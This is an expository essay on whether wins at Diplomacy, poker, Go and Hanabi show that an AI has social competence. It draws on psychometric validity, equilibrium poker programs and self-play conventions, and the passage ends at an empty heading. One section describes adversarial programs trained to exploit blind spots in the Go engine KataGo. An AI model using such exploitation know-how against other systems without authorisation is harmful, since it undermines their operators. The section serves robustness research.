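# Game-playing systems that outscore humans without social competence: the validity of games as tests

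## What a game score is supposed to show

Researchers use games such as poker, Hanabi, Diplomacy and Werewolf to test whether AI systems can understand, persuade, deceive and cooperate with others. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues had people play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and conquest, against copies of Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program. A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. But when Cicero tried to persuade a human player to make a move, it succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for people trying to persuade other people.

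Most observers would call a person with Cicero's winning record a gifted negotiator, but calling Cicero one would be wrong, or would at least require other evidence. It would credit Cicero with social competence, the ability to understand, predict, influence and cooperate with others across many situations, including unfamiliar ones. A social game is a game that researchers choose as a test because people seem to need social competence to play it well.

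How strongly a game score supports a conclusion about social competence depends a good deal on the kind of player that earned it. A purpose-built system, such as Cicero, is designed or trained to play one game or a fixed set of games. A general model is usually a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text, that has not been trained specifically for the game.

### Chess as a measure of mind

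The habit of treating success at a game as evidence of a mind began with chess. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, traces it to the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton that the engineer Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1770. The Turk toured Europe for 84 years and beat Napoleon and Benjamin Franklin, with a human player hidden inside. It fascinated educated Europeans because they regarded chess as one of the highest achievements of the human intellect, so a machine that could play it would seem to have a mind.

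In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon noted that people generally consider skilful chess to require thinking. A machine that played well would therefore force us "either to admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to narrow our concept of thinking. By 1973 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, had written that whoever built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". His colleague Allen Newell listed what psychologists had found in human players: planning, evaluation, elaborate use of memory and several kinds of learning. Researchers hoped that a chess program would need all of these.

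Playing chess well turned out to need almost none of the abilities it was supposed to show. The method that prevailed, minimax search, was already in Shannon's paper. The program lists its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers, down to some fixed depth. It scores each final position with a formula in which a queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small corrections for factors such as mobility. Then it works backwards, assuming the opponent will always choose the most damaging reply, and plays the move whose worst outcome is least bad. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first.

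Shannon expected little of this exhaustive approach and preferred a selective program that would consider only promising lines, as masters do. But minimax was easy to program and played better on faster computers, and by the 1970s it had replaced the alternatives. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue used it to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The computer scientist John McCarthy, quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*, said that such programs play at grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". Similarly, according to Ensmenger's history, the programs got much better at chess, but researchers learned little of theoretical interest from them.

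### Games chosen for the other players

A defender of games as tests can reply that chess was a poor choice. Both players see the whole board, and a move that works against the best possible reply works against any opponent, so the program can ignore who its opponent is. Perhaps a game in which other people's knowledge and wishes matter would be harder to win by calculation.

Game theorists sort games by how the players' interests relate. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one side's gain is the other side's loss. Poker also adds hidden cards and bluffing. In a common-payoff game, all the players win or lose together. In Hanabi, for example, players can see everyone's cards except their own, and the team has to play the cards in the right order using a limited number of hints. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. Diplomacy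 starts seven powers at roughly equal strength, so a player needs allies to make progress and then usually has to betray them to win. In Werewolf, a secret minority plays against a majority who must work out, by talking, which players are lying.

All four games appear to call for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and intend. A Hanabi player considers why a teammate gave one hint and not another, and a poker player considers which hands would explain a bet. The designers of a Hanabi benchmark, quoted by VentureBeat in 2022, had a broader aim. They said AI systems will have to be able to cooperate, especially with humans, because so much of human life consists of dealing with other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues hold that mastering Diplomacy requires persuasion and deception.

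Benchmark makers now say similar things about general models. Google DeepMind's Game Arena is a public platform on which language models play one another. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) introduces Werewolf as a test of the "soft skills" that AI assistants will need, such as communication and negotiation, and describes these as "the same capabilities agents need to collaborate effectively with humans". Kelly also says that poker requires models to infer opponents' hands and adapt to their styles. IBM Research's *Can LLMs learn social skills by playing games?* describes TextArena, a library of text games that 216 language models had by then played more than 100,000 times.

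Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the 2025 post that launched the Game Arena, called games "a robust signal" of models' "general problem-solving intelligence". It also conceded that specialised engines such as Stockfish, the leading chess program, would beat every frontier model at chess. If a chess result signalled general intelligence regardless of the player, Stockfish would be more intelligent than any language model. Google's answer is that language models, unlike Stockfish, are not built to specialise in any game, and Kelly adds that they play from patterns and something like intuition, much as people do. That is a fair answer, but it makes the claim depend on how the player acquired its skill rather than on the score, and a leaderboard doesn't show how players acquired their skill.

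### From a score to a capacity

The inference that a social game invites runs like this:

1. The system scored highly: it won so many matches, under these rules, against these opponents.
2. So it is skilled at this game, and would go on winning against other opponents and in other matches.
3. So it is socially competent, and would understand, influence and cooperate with others outside the game.

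Only the first line is a record of what happened. The second does not follow from the first if the opponents were weak or were copies of the winner, or if the organisers cut most of the game out. The third does not follow from the second if the system's skill comes from something other than social competence. Newspapers tend to draw both inferences at once. Wongkamjan and colleagues quote the Washington Post, which called Cicero "adept at negotiation and trickery" when the published evidence was mainly games won.

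Psychologists faced this problem decades before AI researchers did, because they too measure things that nobody can observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the standard treatment, defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", such as anxiety or social competence. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the construct it is meant to measure.

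Their example shows how to establish it. Suppose that scores on a questionnaire correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the questionnaire is only used to predict sweating. But if somebody claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, they have to consider rival explanations, such as that it may measure academic ambition. The investigator then collects findings that the two explanations would predict differently. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with vocational aims or social class, ambition looks much less likely. A Diplomacy score needs the same treatment. The obvious rival to social competence as an explanation is tactical calculation, and the two explanations predict different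 results when a program can no longer talk.

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) names two ways a test can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out an important part of the capacity. For example, a Diplomacy match in which players can't send messages leaves out negotiation. Construct-irrelevant variance means something other than the capacity raises or lowers scores. Messick calls the upward effect construct-irrelevant easiness. His example is a sight-reading test in which some musicians have already practised the piece, so their good performance doesn't show how well they sight-read.

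Bots have beaten people at the shooting game Counter-Strike since the 1990s because fast reflexes and accurate aim help so much. Yet the game also involves teamwork, long-term planning and incomplete information, which make it seem like a hard test, as Noam Brown pointed out to VentureBeat. Brown, a researcher at Meta who worked on poker and Diplomacy programs, judges a benchmark by whether the techniques needed to play well are harder for machines than for humans. He gave communication and fast adaptation as examples.

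A game score can also make a system look less capable than it is. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 21.1% required answers in a particular format, which can itself be difficult for a model. A model that loses at Werewolf because it garbles its votes may still be able to spot a liar. The review also found that only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark, and that 32.4% compared the models with a human baseline. These findings are a reason not to assume that a benchmark measures what its name suggests, although they cover language-model benchmarks of every sort, published from 2018 to 2024, and games are a small part of that field.

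Messick also insisted that validity belongs to the meaning of a score and never to the test itself, because scores depend on who takes the test as well as on its content. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies a related idea to machine learning, arguing that researchers should state the conclusion they want to draw and the conditions under which the score would support it. The same game can therefore be a decent test of people and a useless test of some programs.

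### Why the same score means less from a machine

When a person plays a game well, it is reasonable to infer that they have a broader ability. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains that no one is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used general intelligence to learn it, and can use that intelligence for other things. The same reasoning applies to Diplomacy. A person cannot search millions of positions or practise for a thousand years, so they have to rely on the faculties they also use with colleagues, relatives and strangers. The inference is still only a presumption, because these games began as entertainment, not tests, and an excellent poker player may be hopeless at a dinner party.

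Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, rates chess play on a scale that looks like IQ, with a human average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Magnus Carlsen scores 161 in world championship games, and Stockfish, across all its versions, scores 172 in games between engines. Ismail calls this number an intelligence score. The label does little harm for Carlsen, but it is odd for Stockfish, which can only play chess.

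The condition that fails here is called measurement invariance. A test has it between two groups if members with the same amount of the trait get the same distribution of scores. In symbols, F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), where X is the score, ξ the trait and g the group. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that researchers who give human tests to language models rarely check for it. They compare this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. They cite *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which found that models' scores on human tests of sexism, racism and morality did not match their behaviour in related tasks. They add that nobody can prove that a language model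 lacks personality, only that a given test does not measure it in the model as it does in people.

Some invented numbers make the point precise. Take 200 people, half of whom have social competence, and suppose that 50% of those who have it reach the top score in some social game, against 5% of those who lack it. That gives 50 competent top scorers and 5 others. A top scorer then has the capacity with probability 50/55, or about 91%, where the figure before the test was 50%. Now take 200 programs, again half of them socially competent, and suppose that calculation lets a program reach the top score equally often without the capacity. There are 50 top scorers of each kind, and the probability stays at 50%. In Bayes's rule the difference lies in a single term:

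P(capacity | top score) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × *q*)

Here *q* is the share of those without the capacity who reach the top score anyway. The probability that a top scorer has the capacity is 91% with *q* at 0.05, 67% at 0.25, and 50% at 0.5. Most disputes about what a game result means come from disagreement about *q*. An experiment in which a program wins by non-social means is evidence that *q* is high for programs of that type. It does not push the probability towards zero, because a worthless test leaves the probability unchanged. The probability before the test is also open to argument. If only one candidate in ten had the capacity to begin with, even the good human test, with *q* at 0.05, would raise the probability to only 53%.

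Chollet argues that *q* is so high for purpose-built systems because developers can produce skill at any fixed task by supplying built-in knowledge or training data. Deep Blue's built-in knowledge included its search procedure and its formula for grading positions. Generating training data for a game takes only computing time, because developers can use self-play, in which copies of the system play each other and learn from the results. Chollet imagines the extreme case of a lookup table that stores a good action for a vast number of situations and, in a new one, returns the action for the nearest match. With enough entries, it would play any video game well, but nobody would credit it with understanding.

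OpenAI Five, a system for the team game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It defeated a professional team and won 99.4% of its games when OpenAI opened it to the public. Within days, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it. It had learned only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Chollet concludes that intelligence lies in how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and that skill at a task the developers knew in advance does not measure it.

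There is an old complaint against arguments of this kind. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, a chorus of critics declared that it wasn't thinking. Chollet replies that the complaint confuses a process with its product: the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to the engineers who wrote it. One can accept this without accepting his whole theory. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a sympathetic but critical response, doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, while agreeing that training data and prior knowledge can inflate performance at a single task. The case against reading social competence off a game score needs only that second, weaker claim. (Some researchers would resist even so, on the ground that winning social games is what social intelligence consists in.)

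General models fall somewhere between Carlsen and Stockfish. Chollet described the deep-learning systems of 2019 as able to generalise only to situations close to their training data. That description no longer fits models that play chess, poker and Werewolf without being built for any of them. Like a human player, a general model draws on abilities that it also uses elsewhere, but its training data very probably contained more strategy advice and records of play than anyone could read in a lifetime. Google's launch post gives this as a weakness of existing benchmarks, since it can be hard to tell whether models "are actually solving problems or just remembering answers". Recall is less useful against a live opponent, though well-known openings, stock bluffs and standard accusations still help somewhat. For these models *q* is unknown and probably differs between games.

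## Winning at bluffing games by calculation

Anyone who knows the rules of poker and some school algebra can work out how often to bluff before meeting the opponent, and programs that do this on a very large scale have beaten top professionals. Yet bluffing looks like the most social part of the game, because a player who bets on a worthless hand is trying to make somebody else believe something false. Good human players also adjust their bluffs to each opponent.

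### A game with one bet

Two players, a bettor and a caller, compete for a pot of 1. The bettor gets a hand that wins half the time, and only the bettor knows whether it is a winner. The bettor may check, in which case the winning hand takes the pot, or bet 1. After a bet, the caller either folds, which gives the bettor the pot, or calls by adding 1, and then the winning hand takes everything.

A bettor who bets only winning hands averages 0.5, because a sensible caller folds to every bet. Now let the bettor bet all the winning hands and some of the losing ones, and let *b* be the share of bets that are bluffs. Calling gains 2 against a bluff (the pot plus the bet) and loses 1 against a winning hand, while folding gains nothing. The caller is indifferent between the two when

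2*b* − (1 − *b*) = 0, which gives *b* = 1/3.

One bet in three should be a bluff. If the bettor bluffs less often, the caller does best to fold every time, so the bettor could have bluffed more. If the bettor bluffs more often, the caller does best to call every time, and the bluffs lose money. Since winning and losing hands are equally common, the bettor reaches the right ratio by betting every winning hand and half of the losing ones.

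How often the caller should call, *c*, depends on the bettor's choice with a losing hand. Checking earns 0. Bluffing earns 1 if the caller folds and loses 1 if the caller calls, so the bettor is indifferent when

(1 − *c*) − *c* = 0, which gives *c* = 1/2.

A winning hand now earns 1 when the caller folds and 2 when the caller calls, or 1.5 on average. A losing hand averages 0. The bettor's expected share is therefore 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.75, up from 0.5 without bluffing. The bluffs themselves only break even, but they force the caller to call half the time, so the bettor wins more with winning hands.

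Here is the bettor's average share for other combinations of habits:

| Losing hands the bettor bluffs with | Caller always folds | Caller calls half the time | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Every value in the middle row is 0.75. A program that bluffs with half its losing hands gets that amount whether the caller is timid or reckless, human or machine. To play this way, it needs only a source of random numbers.

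### What the minimax theorem guarantees

The flat row is an instance of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the first player's average winnings when the first player uses strategy *x* and the second uses *y*, where a strategy may mix actions at random. In every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies,

max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = *v*.

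The first player has a strategy that earns at least *v* on average against any strategy, and the second player has one that holds the first to at most *v* on average against any strategy. When both players use these equilibrium strategies, neither gains by deviating alone. In the one-bet game, *v* is 0.75. The players' shares in that game add up to 1 instead of 0, but subtracting a constant from each share makes them add up to 0. If the players swap seats after every hand, the advantage of the better seat cancels out, and a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average to anybody.

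A strategy's exploitability is how far its earnings fall short of the guaranteed *v* against the opponent best able to beat it. In the one-bet game, never bluffing has an exploitability of 0.25, because a caller who always folds cuts the bettor's share to 0.5. Always bluffing has the same exploitability, because a caller who always calls also cuts the share to 0.5. Bluffing with half the losing hands has an exploitability of 0.

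*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports that every program that had by then surpassed people at checkers, chess, Go or two-player poker was built to approximate an equilibrium rather than to detect and exploit opponents' weaknesses. The guarantee that an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, covers only two-player zero-sum games. It does not apply to cooperative games, where copies of a program can settle on signals that no outsider understands.

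### Learning to bluff from regret

Real poker is too large to solve by algebra. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points (Brown and Sandholm, 2018, *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*), so no computer can go through the whole game even once. Poker programs instead approach an equilibrium through a kind of self-play called counterfactual regret minimisation, which builds on a simpler procedure, regret matching.

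In regret matching, a program tracks each action's regret, which is how many more points it would have scored so far by always playing that action. In the next round, it chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regrets. Suppose it opens a game of rock-paper-scissors with rock and loses a point to paper. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won a point, so its regret is 2. In the second round, the program therefore plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. When two copies play each other this way for long enough, each copy's average play approaches the equilibrium of one third each for rock, paper and scissors.

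A hand of poker contains a sequence of decisions, and counterfactual regret minimisation keeps separate totals for each of them. In the version that Brown and Sandholm used, one round goes like this:

1. Deal a hand and choose one of the players to update. In the first round, every action is equally likely.
2. At each of that player's decisions, try every available action and play it out to the end of the hand. At the opponent's decisions, draw one action at random from the opponent's current strategy.
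3. Carry the results back up to each decision, and average them according to how likely the player currently is to choose each action.
4. Add to each action's regret its own result minus that average.
5. Raise the probability of the actions with high regret, then switch players and deal again.

The procedure is called "counterfactual" because the program learns from what would have happened after actions it did not choose. It can compute these outcomes because it plays every player's side. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the strategies used during training converges to an equilibrium.

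The one-bet game shows why the average strategy matters. If the bettor bluffs with every losing hand, half of all bets are bluffs, calling earns 0.5 on average, and the regret for not calling builds up. Once the caller calls nearly every bet, each bluff loses nearly 1, so the regret for not checking builds up and the bettor bluffs less. Calling then stops being profitable, and the cycle continues. The two strategies keep cycling, but their averages settle at bluffing with half the losing hands and calling half the bets. The program learns to bluff from arithmetic on its own results, without any data from human play.

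### Libratus

Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University. The program first solved a simplified version of the game that treated a $101 bet as a $100 bet and similar hands on the later betting rounds as identical. This gave it a rough strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint. From the third of the four betting rounds onwards, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the situation it was in.

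Earlier programs had refined their play in the same way, but they assumed that the opponent was following the blueprint. An opponent could exploit this crude model by playing differently. Libratus looked instead for a strategy that would leave the opponent no better off than under the blueprint, whatever cards the opponent held. Brown and Sandholm compared the two methods on small poker games in which they could calculate a strategy's exploitability exactly. They measured it in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand. In one game, the blueprint alone had an exploitability of 41.3. Refining it on the assumption about the opponent raised this to 397, while the safer method lowered it to 9.84. In another game, the assumption happened to work better, giving an exploitability of 5.51, compared with 22.6 for the safer method.

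In January 2017 Libratus played two-player no-limit hold'em against four specialists in the game, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. They played 120,000 hands against it over 20 days and divided a $200,000 prize pool largely according to how well each had done. Libratus beat each of them, and won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand overall (p = 0.0002 if the hands are treated as independent). It finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, or just under $15 a hand, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

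Libratus did use some information about its opponents. Each night it picked out first-round bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any size in its blueprint, and calculated responses to them. These were mostly equilibrium responses, which would work against anyone who bet those amounts. Brown and Sandholm concede that one variant was "even exploitative", because it assumed that the opponent would bet only the new size, but Libratus used it only against opponents who bet that size most of the time. Libratus used the professionals' bets to decide which gaps in its table of responses to fill first, although someone watching the match might have thought it was getting to know the four men.

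### Pluribus and the loss of the guarantee

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, plays the more common six-player game. With more than two players, even a perfect equilibrium strategy can lose. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player chooses a point on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If three players each calculate a different equilibrium and take their place in it, they will probably end up unevenly spaced, and at least one could do better by moving. Counterfactual regret minimisation also does not necessarily converge to an equilibrium with six players. Brown and Sandholm therefore dropped equilibrium as the goal and aimed for a program that would consistently beat elite professionals.

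The poker program Pluribus calculated its blueprint strategy in eight days of self-play on one 64-core server, at a cost of about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. During a hand, it searched ahead and assumed that each remaining player might follow either the blueprint or a version of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. It used these four possibilities in place of a model of its opponents, whether they were champions or beginners, and never changed its strategy in response to how they had been playing.

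Brown and Sandholm tested it in two formats:

| Format | Hands | Pluribus's margin per hand, in thousandths of a big blind | Standard error | p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals, one Pluribus | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| One professional, five copies of Pluribus | 10,000 | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |

The professionals in the first format came from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson played 5,000 hands each. Elias lost by 40 (p = 0.033) and Ferguson by 25 (p = 0.107), so Ferguson's result alone could easily be luck. Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker* puts the margin against five professionals at about $5 a hand, or $1,000 an hour, if each chip were worth a dollar.

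This is weaker evidence than the Libratus match. All the p values come from one-tailed tests, which test only whether Pluribus was winning, and even after a statistical correction for luck, the margin of 48 is less than two standard errors from zero. A two-tailed test would put it just outside the usual 5% threshold. Still, Pluribus came out ahead in both formats. Each player also kept a fixed alias, so the professionals could study Pluribus's habits over the 12 days, but its results showed no sign that they had found a weakness.

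### Does this count as reading people?

One could object that Pluribus does use something like theory of mind, because it takes account of what other players can infer from its behaviour. Before acting, it calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding, and balances its bets across them so that opponents cannot work out which one it has.

The objection has some merit, since poker does reward keeping track of who knows what. But Pluribus guards against the inferences of an ideal reasoner who knows its strategy. It doesn't work out what any particular opponent believes or wants, and its calculation would be the same if a nervous beginner took the champion's seat. We would not consider a person socially competent if they treated everyone as the same ideal reasoner.

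Equilibrium play earns less than it could against weak opponents. Against someone who always plays rock, the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and averages 0 per round. A player who notices the habit switches to paper and averages 1. In the one-bet game, the equilibrium bettor gets 0.75 from a caller who always folds, while a bettor who notices gets 1. In poker, an equilibrium player doesn't seek out opponents' mistakes but still profits from them, often by a lot, because the game is complex enough that most people make many.

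Brown and Sandholm gave up the extra winnings from exploiting opponents' weaknesses partly because a player who departs from equilibrium to do so becomes exploitable in turn. They also write that existing techniques for learning those weaknesses needed too many hands to compete with people, except in small games. So in 2019 machines beat human players while still being worse than them at finding and exploiting an opponent's weaknesses, the skill that makes poker look like a social game. A match against elite professionals does little to test that skill, because they have few glaring habits to exploit.

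So among programs that calculate equilibria, the share that reach a top poker score without social competence (the *q* of the previous section) must be high. This doesn't settle what a poker score means for language models, which weren't built to run these calculations. The problem also arises in other two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy carries the same guarantee. One example is Colonel Blotto, in which two commanders secretly divide their troops among several battlefields.

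### Superhuman Go programs that fall for a trick

A winning record also doesn't show that a program has low exploitability, because the record covers only the opponents it faced, while exploitability depends on the opponent best able to beat it. When Brown and Sandholm removed rarely used actions from Libratus's blueprint, its results against an older program appeared to improve, from an average loss of 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand to a gain of 18 (with wide margins of error), but the strategy also became more predictable and therefore more exploitable. They suggest that OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program that lost to members of the public after beating professionals, may have had a related problem, since its training method did not guarantee an equilibrium.

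Go is the clearest demonstration. It has no hidden cards and nobody regards it as a social game, but it is a two-player zero-sum game, and the best programs are far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary, a second program built only to beat KataGo, by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

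Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the team restricted when KataGo could pass, this adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained another adversary, which lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then encircles the surrounding stones and captures them. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

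The adversary wins less often when KataGo examines more positions before each move. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo examined ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

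Yet the adversary is terrible at Go. Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points in the two games listed on the team's *Human games* page. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the world's best professionals, and a novice beats the adversary, so no single scale of strength fits all three results. Against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, the adversary won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games. These results complicate the idea that exploiting an opponent is the social part of a game, because the adversary's model of KataGo was about as good as possible but of little use against other opponents.

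Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used the same strategy without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on the Go server KGS, and also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start. With that advantage, a top human player would be practically certain to beat anyone. By contrast, when the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, it was Shin who had a head start, of two stones, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). KataGo is as strong in ordinary play as its record suggests, and the flaw did not lower that record until somebody looked for it.

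KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the trick was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested this defence and two of their own by training new adversaries against each. Their first defence put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat it and it learned to resist. Their second replaced KataGo's convolutional neural network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the blind spot.

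| Defence | New attack | Attacker's wins | Positions the defender examined per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the trick (December 2023 version) | A different trick, which induces KataGo to give away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Training on examples of the trick (May 2024 version) | Encirclement | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Encirclement | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | Encirclement | 78% | 65,536 |

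The defences helped. New attacks mostly took more computing power than attacks on the undefended program, and some stopped working once the defender searched deeply. One attack won 81% of games against the nine-round defender when it searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, which gives them some hope that training against a large enough collection of attacks would protect the program from new ones. But no defence withstood an attacker trained specifically to beat it. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same encirclement, which amateurs easily learn to avoid and a human strong enough to beat KataGo's opponents would be unlikely to keep falling for.

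None of this shows that Libratus has a similar weakness. Both Go teams mention counterfactual regret minimisation as a method that might produce less exploitable players, although neither tested it. KataGo's type of network is unlikely to be the cause of its weakness, since the vision transformer was beaten too. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only meets opponents with its own strength and way of reasoning may never come across the positions it misjudges.

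## High scores with copies of oneself in cooperative games

A program trained only by self-play in a cooperative game has never played with a partner whose habits differ from its own. Copies of such a program can score almost perfectly as a team even though each copy is nearly useless as a partner for anyone else.

### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows how this happens with a one-move game. Two players who cannot talk each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, the team receives that lever's payoff, and nothing otherwise. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9.

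Two copies that train together can settle on any of the nine levers that pay 1, and they score 1 every time. Programs that train separately each settle on one of the nine independently, so two of them match about one time in nine and average about 0.11. They would score 0.9 with the tenth lever, because it is the only one that both players can single out.

Self-play leads away from that answer. At the start of training, each copy chooses at random, so a lever's expected payoff is its payoff times the 1/10 chance that the partner also chooses it. This is 0.1 for each of the nine levers and 0.09 for the tenth, so both copies learn to avoid the tenth. One copy then happens to choose one of the nine slightly more often than the others. That lever becomes the best choice for the other copy too, and both choose it more and more until they always do. Another training run can settle on a different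 lever. The result is a convention, a shared way of acting that works only if all partners know it.

A policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation, and J(π, π′) is the average score when one player follows policy π and the other follows π′. The self-play score of π is J(π, π). Its cross-play score is J(π, π′) where π′ comes from a separate training run, usually averaged over many such partners. In the lever game, the self-play score is 1 and the average cross-play score is 0.11. Self-play training raises J(π, π) without taking J(π, π′) into account.

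Poker programs avoid this problem because equilibria in two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable. One player can use its strategy from one equilibrium while the opponent uses its strategy from another, and each is still guaranteed at least its equilibrium payoff on average. In the lever game, both players choosing lever 3 is one equilibrium and both choosing lever 7 is another, but if one player chooses 3 and the other chooses 7, they get nothing.

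The lever game leaves out the cues that people rely on to coordinate. Hu and colleagues mention the old puzzle of where two friends should meet if they lose each other in New York. People answer it by thinking of places that both would find obvious, but the levers have no labels or positions to make one of the nine stand out.

### Hanabi as a test of theory of mind

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed the card game Hanabi as a benchmark because people seem to learn it by reasoning about one another's beliefs and intentions. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. Two to five players try to build a stack in each colour, from 1 up to 5. They hold four or five cards each, facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player does one of these things:

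- **Hint:** name a colour or a rank and point out all the cards of that kind in one teammate's hand. This costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
- **Discard:** throw away a card and recover a token.
- **Play:** put down a card. If it comes next in its colour's stack, the team gains a point, and if not, the team loses one of its three lives.

After playing or discarding a card, a player draws a new one, and completing a stack earns back a token. The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or one round after the deck runs out. A perfect score is 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores 0, although many researchers count the cards it had played by then.

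Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints, too few to identify the colour and rank of all 25 cards it needs to play. Players therefore have to read more into a hint than it literally says. Even beginners do this in their first game. If a teammate points out a single red card, they assume it is playable, since there would be little reason to mention it otherwise.

Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse. Suppose the team needs the red 1 and the white 2. Player A can see that B has just drawn the red 1 and that C holds the red 2. A tells C, "This card is a 2." C takes it for the white 2 and intends to play it. B can see that the card is red, realises that C is about to make a mistake, and wonders why A would cause one. The only sensible explanation is that B holds the red 1, so B plays the newest card, and C's red 2 can then be played. One hint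 gets two cards played, but B has to work out both C's false belief and A's intention.

Bard and colleagues set two challenges for systems that play Hanabi, which were to score well in self-play and to play well with unfamiliar teammates. They thought self-play was probably the easier challenge, and warned that a policy is of little use if teammates have to follow it exactly. A year later, Hu and colleagues reported that the vast majority of Hanabi research had been on self-play.

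### Near-perfect scores from private codes

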